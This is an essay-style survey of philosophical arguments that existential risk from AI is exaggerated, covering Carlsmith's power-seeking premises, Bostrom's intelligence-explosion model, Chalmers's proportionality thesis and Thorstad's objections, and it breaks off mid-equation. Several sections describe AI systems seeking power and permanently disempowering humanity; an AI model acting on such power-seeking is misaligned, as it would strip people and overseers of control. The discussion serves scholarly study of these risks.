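# The philosophical case that existential risk from AI is exaggerated, and the replies to it

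## The claims under dispute and the philosophers who doubt them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of events, and with it most of what their descendants might have achieved.

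Writers often state their views on AI risk as credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and these vary widely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), surveying the arguments in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small but vocal group who take extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI, other theorists who think catastrophe unlikely but worth studying and preventing, and others who doubt that the risk is even that serious. The doubters include several academic philosophers, of whom David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University has written the most. They hold that the probabilities being cited are higher than the evidence supports. Governments have already begun to respond to the concern, with the British prime minister convening an international summit in 2023. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that concern on this scale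 should rest on a correspondingly strong argument.

Two arguments do most of the work. One depends on AI improving itself at great speed, and the other does not.

### The argument from an intelligence explosion

The older argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) breaks it into three claims, one about AI's capabilities and two about its goals.

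The claim about ability, known as the singularity hypothesis, is that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond humans. The statistician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in 1966. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a still better machine, which would do the same, in a process called recursive self-improvement. The resulting period of accelerating growth is called the intelligence explosion. Bostrom expects superintelligence to emerge over minutes, hours or days, or failing that over months or years, which is fast enough that a single project could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. Its AI could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

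Great ability is harmless in an agent with good aims, so the argument also has to deal with motives. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses about them. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a program that aims to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, without ever concluding that it should try to win. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as power. A system that only wants to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or pay for computers.

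Together, the claims describe an AI that can impose its will on the world, might not care about people, and has a use for the resources people depend on. The conclusion is that humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe unless somebody takes significant corrective measures.

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so high intelligence might still tend to go with decent goals in practice. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue for something like this. They claim that a machine with general intelligence in the full sense could reflect on its own goals, and would revise them in search of rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination, and they see no reason to expect better of machines. Their reply is a good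 reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it doesn't show that bad ones are likely. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues that the important question is which goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain these.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

The best-known statement of the second argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021; "the power-seeking report" for short), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier writers on very rapid progress, on recursive self-improvement and on a single system coming to dominate the world. He presents a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070 and assesses each on the assumption that the ones before it are true. The labels are Thorstad's.

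1. *Possibility.* It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business or military strategy, and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people would do for those plans.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
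3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. *Power-seeking.* Some of the deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with very large effects, which Carlsmith pictures as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
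5. *Disempowerment.* This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe.* The loss will amount to an existential catastrophe.

The third premise depends on misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals, or shows behaviour, that its designers did not intend and would not want. Authors differ on whether the word properly applies to the goals or to the behaviour, but the degree of misalignment matters far more here. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but it would not be a cause for alarm. To get from misalignment to disempowerment, the argument needs systems misaligned badly enough to accept the ruin of humanity in order to get what they want. Much of the later dispute is over whether anyone has given good reason to expect such systems.

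The six premises could come true without any single machine taking over the world. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position with that of chimpanzees today, who are powerless even though no one person or institution rules the earth. Many AI systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating with one another, could leave people similarly powerless. An intelligence explosion would make things worse, mainly by shortening the time people had to notice and correct failures, but Carlsmith thinks correction could also fail under gradual progress if the technical problem remained unsolved and competition put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

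He assigned a credence to each of the six premises and multiplied them, which gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He warned that the numbers "should be held very lightly". Plausible low and high inputs gave products from roughly 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also had a background sense that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and he noted that he mostly discussed the question with people already worried about it. However, the product leaves out catastrophes that would happen without all six premises holding, so it is strictly a lower bound.

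### Three things "exaggerated" can mean

Someone who calls the risk exaggerated might mean that the catastrophe cannot happen, that it is possible but very improbable, or that the published probabilities lack support. Critics easily shift between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

Showing that the catastrophe is impossible would require a result, for example in mathematics or physics, that rules out every way it could happen. A record of failed predictions would not be enough, because something that has not happened for a long time can still happen.

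To show that existential catastrophe from AI is very improbable, a critic needs positive grounds for a low probability. These might be measured trends that run against the argument for risk, or good reasons to think that some necessary step will fail. One improbable premise is enough. If the right credence in disempowerment, given the premises before it, is 1%, then the product of all six probabilities cannot exceed 1%, however probable the other five premises are. But the 1% needs justification, just as Carlsmith's figures do.

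A critic can show that a published probability lacks support just by showing that the reasons given for it are inadequate. This is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but less follows from it. If a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from a horoscope, the diagnosis is worthless, but the patient may still have pneumonia. Similarly, an unsupported estimate of catastrophe may still be true, or too low; Carlsmith's own figure at least doubled in about a year. A reader who rejects the bad arguments is left with whatever they had reason to believe before hearing them. Thorstad thinks that claims this extraordinary should start with a low probability and stay there until strong evidence arrives. He relies on that principle to get from "unsupported" to "improbable", and the principle is itself open to dispute.

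Thorstad's claims differ in strength across his papers. He says that the singularity hypothesis is improbable, but is explicit that his reasons do not make it physically impossible. He concludes only that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence fail to establish the strong version that a forecast of catastrophe requires.

How large the risk is and whether reducing it is worth the cost are separate questions. Someone could put the risk at 10% and believe that nothing anyone can do now would help, or put it at 0.1% and still want a great deal of money spent on reducing it. Both questions arise in debates about longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Thorstad has also criticised estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. According to a summary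 of his working paper on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, he argues that standard models omit morally relevant parameters and so inflate that value by many orders of magnitude. This argument could be right or wrong whether the risk from AI is 10% or close to zero.

### Who doubts what

Thorstad attacks both arguments, and the best-known part of his case disputes the growth that an intelligence explosion would require. J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an AI would want if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds support for only some of the supposedly convergent goals. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the alarming conclusions drawn from instrumental convergence do not follow on the leading philosophical accounts of what it is to promote a goal. David Wallace, best known for his work in the philosophy of physics, reviewed the power-seeking report and gave his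 own probability estimates. Adam Bales, one of the survey's three authors, distinguishes several senses of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

A few philosophers give reasons to reject the last premise. For example, if creating happy people does not make the world better, then a future without humanity may not be a catastrophe. Evidence about AI cannot settle this disagreement because it is about value.

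### The claim that human-level AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than any of these. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; first published 2022), they argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They restate the case and answer objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

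They reason that a computer executes algorithms, and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can build an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what that system does. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism that constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only in part, and for limited purposes.

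Landgrebe and Smith's formal version of the argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. They give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because wealth over many rounds follows the geometric mean, √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Machine learning fits a program to past data and relies on future data coming from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so this condition always fails and good performance in training does not guarantee good performance later.

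The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe its long-run behaviour exactly, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument must therefore rest on complexity, and on the claim that no adequate model of the relevant kind will ever exist. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they establish only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and do not rule out other kinds of theory.

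Another objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a simulation would need the governing equations and the exact starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that nobody can obtain either. This is a fair reply to the argument from brain simulation, but a weaker one to engineers who aren't trying to copy a brain. Programs built without a model of the human nervous system defeat the best human players at strategy games.

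They also dismiss the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report rising scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of those problems, and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The audit is therefore good evidence that the benchmark measured coding ability badly, but much weaker evidence that the models were worse than they seemed.

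Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right about human-level intelligence, Carlsmith's argument could still hold. His first premise requires only planning systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, not a machine that matches people at everything.

Thorstad calls such doubts "well taken" but sets them aside because many AI researchers reject them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level. He still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, because he does not believe that machines that got that far would then improve at anything like the rate the hypothesis requires.

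## Reasons to doubt that AI intelligence will explode

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI systems could become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as humans by improving themselves. He then argues that two leading philosophical arguments for such growth are too weak to overcome those doubts.

### The three parts of the hypothesis

A singularity hypothesis claims that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the discontinuity is the point after which the fate of humanity depends mainly on those agents.

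The third part determines how far the growth has to go. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine that merely outperformed the best living scientist would fall well short of either threshold.

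Thorstad therefore says that the growth must be "sustained". A commenter on the *Summary* of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum asks why, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough. One reply is that accelerating growth that soon stops would resemble the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. So "sustained" refers to the factor by which the quantity grows, not how long that takes.

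### Four kinds of growth

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and takes a year to double. How fast it grows after that depends on the kind of growth.

Linear growth adds the same amount to a quantity every year, giving 1, 2, 3. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, giving 1, 2, 4, 8. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, the quantity grows to infinity within two years. Logistic growth looks exponential at first but levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

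The table shows how much difference this makes. The constant k has whatever value makes the first doubling take one year.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dI/dt = k | 9 years | 999 years |
| Exponential | dI/dt = kI | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Hyperbolic | dI/dt = kI² | 1.8 years | just under 2 years |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | dI/dt = kI(1 − I/100) | 3.4 years | never |

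Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but not in relative terms, since the percentage increase stays the same. Thorstad points out that it is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. This is why most authors who model an explosion use hyperbolic growth.

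The early part of a logistic curve is very hard to tell apart from an exponential, so a record of fast growth doesn't show that fast growth will continue. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model that had the population becoming infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

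Defenders of explosive growth can accept this example. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working on such models believes a real quantity will reach infinity. These modelers expect the model to fail before then, and claim only that it fits well up to that point. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities. The ceiling on population appears to be less than three times the 1975 level. A ceiling on AI at three times the human level would refute the singularity hypothesis, but a ceiling at a million times would not, and the history of population is no evidence of which is more likely.

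### Bostrom's growth model

Thorstad's main example is a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit.

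To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom makes an assumption about each. People outside the system supply a constant amount of effort, c, and the system itself supplies effort equal to its own intelligence, I, so optimization power is c + I. Recalcitrance is 1/I, which means that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one further unit. Dividing one by the other gives:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

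If the system contributed nothing, this would reduce to dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. Setting c = ln 2/18 per month makes that growth double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Now suppose that the system does contribute, and start the clock when I = c, the moment at which it supplies as much effort as everyone else put together. The solution is:

I(t) = c·e^(ct) / (2 − e^(ct))

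The denominator reaches zero when e^(ct) = 2, at exactly 18 months. Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, is ten times its starting level after 15.5, and is a thousand times its starting level after 17.97. It becomes infinite about nineteen hours later. With outside effort alone, it would only have doubled in the same 18 months.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain in intelligence immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a curve can reach infinity by a fixed date. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before that date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. To reach infinity, the rounds must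 get shorter fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do this, but rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

This is a better reason to reject a literal infinity than any analogy with population, but it still allows explosive growth. Suppose each round adds the square of the current level and takes six months. Starting from 1, the system goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, growing more than a thousandfold in two years without ever becoming infinite. Ord concludes that once models include the length of each round, the default form of explosive growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A critic of the singularity hypothesis therefore has to argue against this kind of growth too.

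### Five reasons for doubt

The first reason, from Thorstad, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks exponential or hyperbolic growth through many orders of magnitude is improbable in advance, and that a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it probable.

One comment under the Forum *Summary* disputes that the claim starts out so improbable. It cites work by David Roodman suggesting that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, a forecast of more accelerating growth continues an old pattern. The commenter admits that this wouldn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion, but thinks a large increase in intelligence would be an unsurprising part of such growth. The population record can support either side, since it shows that accelerating growth can last a very long time but can also stop within a few decades.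 Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that the growth rates of population and the economy had risen over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive.

The published article also states its conclusion more cautiously than the draft. In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad calls the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract and recommends a "very low credence". In the journal version, he calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends a "low" credence. He says in both versions that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, though he adds in the journal that others may disagree. However, a claim can be undersupported without being implausible. The other four reasons are meant to supply positive evidence against rapid growth.

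#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish that are easy to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. Similarly, researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so over time they get fewer results from the same amount of effort.

He gives three examples. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold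 between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up with Moore's law only by using vastly more labour and capital.

One objection is that AI researchers might not suffer from this problem. Thorstad concedes that part of the difficulty for people is mastering a growing body of knowledge, which machines handle well. But he argues that the underlying cause lies in the research problems themselves, because any sensible researcher, human or artificial, will use up the easy discoveries first. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a small decline in productivity would compound into a large one.

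This seems right about productivity, but the speed of progress also depends on total effort. Transistor counts kept doubling on schedule during the eighteen-fold decline. AI systems that do research would add to total effort, and there are coherent models in which effort grows faster than difficulty, as another passage in the comments on the *Summary* points out. Thorstad notes that several models favourable to an explosion already include falling productivity. So the evidence on drugs, crops and chips suggests that runaway growth would be harder to achieve, but doesn't rule it out.

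#### Bottlenecks

A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest steps allow. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If an algorithm spends nine-tenths of its running time on steps that can be accelerated and one-tenth on steps that cannot, then making the first group s times faster makes the whole algorithm

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times faster. A tenfold acceleration of nine-tenths of the work gives an overall gain of 5.3, and a thousandfold acceleration gives 9.9. No acceleration, however large, can give more than 10.

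Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, and these may be approaching the best achievable performance. Better hardware requires mining materials, building factories and supplying large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

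The arithmetic is correct, but the tenfold limit applies only to a particular way of doing the job. A method in which the slow steps take up a hundredth of the running time, instead of a tenth, raises the limit to a hundredfold. The arithmetic is also about speed, and a system can become more intelligent without running faster. Thorstad says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports only the first claim.

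Hardware bottlenecks also don't apply equally to every form of self-improvement. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves its software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. The production loop has the longest delays because it requires new factories, whereas the software loop is limited mainly by the time needed to train new models. A software-driven explosion would not have to wait for new mines and factories, although it would still be limited to the chips available.

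#### Physical limits

Fourth, Thorstad argues that any method of improving AI will eventually meet physical and financial obstacles, and that even if engineers find ways around them, growth will slow while they look. Moore's law is again an example. Packing more transistors into the same area greatly increases the energy that must flow through a circuit, which is expensive and risks overheating it. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and at that scale quantum effects begin to interfere.

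Like Thorstad, Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth in speed or intelligence, and that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource such as energy. But he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit, and he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of improved AI. Thorstad's examples show that one technology, the silicon transistor, is close to its own limit. To count strongly against the singularity hypothesis, they would have to show that the limits on AI as a whole are within a few orders of magnitude of the human level, but they don't.

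#### More computing power, modest gains

Fifth, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than processing speed and memory. If it rose in proportion to them, the exponential growth of computing would already imply exponential growth in intelligence. He relies on Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each case, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

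Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He thinks many readers will find this implausible, and he asks anyone who believes it to explain what they mean by intelligence and why increasing it would bring the powers that the singularity hypothesis requires.

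But whether progress is linear depends on the scale, as Ord explains using chess. Researchers usually measure a program's strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the odds that one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every decade. Ord finds it unclear which description is better. Scores with a maximum, such as the percentage of problems a program solves, raise a similar problem, because they can't grow exponentially for long, however the underlying ability grows.

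Chalmers noticed this weakness in his own argument fourteen years before Thorstad's article appeared. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, he wrote, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He proposed considering only measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. This helps little, because few people have any intuition about whether one system is ten times or a thousand times as intelligent as another.

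Part of Thorstad's point holds whichever scale is used. If each further gain of 400 Elo points requires several times as much computing power as the last, developers must keep multiplying their computing power to keep making such gains. He makes a related observation about scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. These are power laws, so each halving of the error multiplies the required input by the same factor, which can be very large. The data don't show whether such gains have large or small effects on the world, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on those effects.

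### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into an explicit argument. In it, AI₁ is the first AI that is more intelligent than any human. If AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that surpasses it by at least as much as it surpasses its creators, then AI₂ can design an AI₃ in the same way, and the sequence continues until it reaches superintelligence.

The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designers. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers himself gives the halving sequence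 as an example of how the thesis might fail, and says that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind.

He argues in only a few sentences that the thesis will nevertheless hold. He suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation. He also observes that the relatively small difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

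Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. The first is that it describes a single moment. A modest advantage in ability has sometimes produced a large advance, but an explosion requires this to keep happening through many rounds of improvement. The second is that Turing worked at the very beginning of computer science, when easy discoveries were still available and diminishing returns were least likely to appear.

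The other objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can avoid this problem by replacing "intelligence" with any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with more still. He does this later in his paper and suggests programming ability as a candidate. Thorstad acknowledges this option but argues that the Turing example then fails for a different reason. Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, so they are not evidence that good designers produce better designers. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person should count as small.

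Both objections seem only to require better evidence from Chalmers, but they succeed against the evidence he gave. Thorstad does make the proportionality thesis slightly easier to attack when he quotes it, because he omits a parenthesis that allows it to cover only "increases of a certain sort". Chalmers also says that the thesis need only hold within one class of systems, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and he mentions 100 as an illustration. Still, a single example from the early days of computing is very weak evidence about the next fifty or a hundred generations of machines.

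Chalmers and Thorstad also disagree less about timing than the word "singularity" suggests. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, and that each of the two further steps, to an AI beyond any human and then to superintelligence, will take no more than decades. This assumes that nothing prevents systems from using their abilities, such as disasters, resource shortages or deliberate decisions to stop. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would increase a thousandfold in twenty. Thorstad considers this too slow for an explosion as most authors describe it, but it would fit within Chalmers's timetable. Someone could therefore accept everything Thorstad says against Bostrom's 18 months and still expect superintelligence on Chalmers's schedule.

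In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers 26 commentaries on his paper and admits that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He calls it a mild disappointment that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his argument may depend largely on it. Thorstad's article, which appeared in print more than a decade later, supplies the kind of criticism he had hoped for.

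The reply also includes a parody of Good's reasoning that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better can't necessarily make pupils 10% better at teaching, and partly because the human brain limits how good a teacher can become. Chalmers says a defender of the intelligence explosion could argue that designing AI is different in these respects. That may be true, but the argument then depends on facts about AI design that Good's reasoning does not provide.

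Chalmers argues that even if the proportionality thesis fails and AI cannot become much more intelligent than people, it might become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and says that it would be many levels beyond us. Thorstad's discussion of Chalmers does not address this possibility, though his point about bottlenecks applies to it. The Manhattan Project had to build huge industrial plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and no amount of fast thinking would have done that in a second. Chalmers's argument is more convincing for work that is mainly thinking, such as mathematics or programming.

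### Bostrom on recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, an intelligence explosion requires a great deal of optimization power and a long period of low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds five specific suggestions in *Superintelligence* for why recalcitrance might be low, and thinks three are plausible but support much less than an explosion.

One of the three suggestions is that the first human-level AI might be a computer simulation of a human brain. Engineers could then improve it quickly, for example by simplifying the simulation so that it ran faster, or by simulating other people's brains as well. Bostrom concedes that these improvements might soon run into diminishing returns. Another suggestion is that an AI could gain a lot by absorbing more material, such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already possesses this knowledge collectively, and that it has improved our abilities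 only to a limited extent. The comparison isn't perfect, because no single person has read it all. The last suggestion is that developers could run an AI on faster or more plentiful hardware. Thorstad responds by referring back to the evidence that large increases in computing power have brought modest gains.

A participant in an online reading group on the book makes a similar criticism on the page *Superintelligence 6*. The participant found the chapter's case for a fast takeoff weak because unused hardware and data can each give only one boost, and developers had probably already used them up. On this reading, the argument must rest mostly on a huge increase in optimization power.

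Bostrom's other two suggestions are that a single insight about software might produce superintelligence in one leap, and that AI systems' general reasoning might become good enough to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad accepts that either could happen, but objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely, and that without such evidence they add little to the hypothesis Bostrom is defending. This is a fair objection to the first suggestion. For the second, we can at least look for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of improving AI.

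#### Moore's law in the model

Bostrom's argument also assumes that recalcitrance is 1/I. To support this, he asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, a rate he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. If the effort was constant, the assumption follows. A capacity that doubles at regular intervals grows in proportion to its current size, so the same effort must be adding more and more capacity.

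Thorstad disputes the history behind Bostrom's model. He says that intelligence has not doubled along with hardware, and that the effort was far from constant, since semiconductor research productivity fell eighteen-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth with the corrected figures.

In the passage Thorstad quotes, Bostrom only asks readers to suppose that effort is constant, and he draws his conclusion only if it is. But the argument still fails, because effort was not constant in the past, so the historical record doesn't support the supposition.

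However, Thorstad's correction is less damaging than he claims, because the two authors measure different things. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more *unit* of intelligence, while the eighteen-fold figure is the increase in the effort needed for one more *doubling*. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. With a doubling every two years, hardware capacity and the number of units added per year both grew by a factor of about 3 million between 1971 and 2014. Effort grew by a factor of 18, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000.

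That fall is smaller than the factor of 3 million that Bostrom's assumption implies, but still very large. If a simple curve is fitted through the two endpoints, recalcitrance falls in proportion to I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1). Once the system's own contribution dominates, the growth rate in Bostrom's equation is then roughly proportional to I^1.8 instead of I². Ord notes that in equations of this kind, any power greater than 1 gives hyperbolic growth. So if intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, correcting the history would delay Bostrom's explosion but not prevent it.

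Thorstad's conclusion thus depends almost entirely on his other correction, that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware. Suppose that every doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence. Then each unit did come to require eighteen times as much effort, so recalcitrance rose, and if the trend continued, growth in Bostrom's model would eventually slow down. If intelligence is instead measured in proportion to hardware, the same history leads to an explosion in the model.

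Changing the scale also affects the assumption that a system contributes research effort in proportion to its intelligence. If doubling the hardware adds only one unit of intelligence, then under this assumption it adds only one unit of research effort. But twice as much hardware can run twice as many copies of the same AI, which could do up to twice as much research. The shape of the growth therefore depends on how much more useful research AI systems do when they improve and how much more research the next improvement takes, not on the unit chosen for intelligence. People can estimate both factors without measuring intelligence.

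## Whether harder research prevents runaway growth

In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even when AI systems do all the research. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the post, though not the paper, is mistaken, because AI systems can do more research after each improvement. Economists have growth models with the same structure.

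The commenter thinks the best case for rapid progress doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. If investment in AI research lowers the cost of a year of a researcher's work fast enough, the amount of useful research could grow hyperbolically. Even if this didn't produce a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, it could produce orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people supply, which may matter almost as much in practice.

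In another discussion on the forum, a defender of the paper answered that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to ask for a strong argument, never as decisive. Both sides can therefore accept that research gets harder, but they disagree about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty.

### Effort against difficulty

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, A has doubled. Suppose that A's percentage growth rate is proportional to

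A^(−b) × E^a

where E is research effort. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a describes how much extra effort helps. If a = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed.

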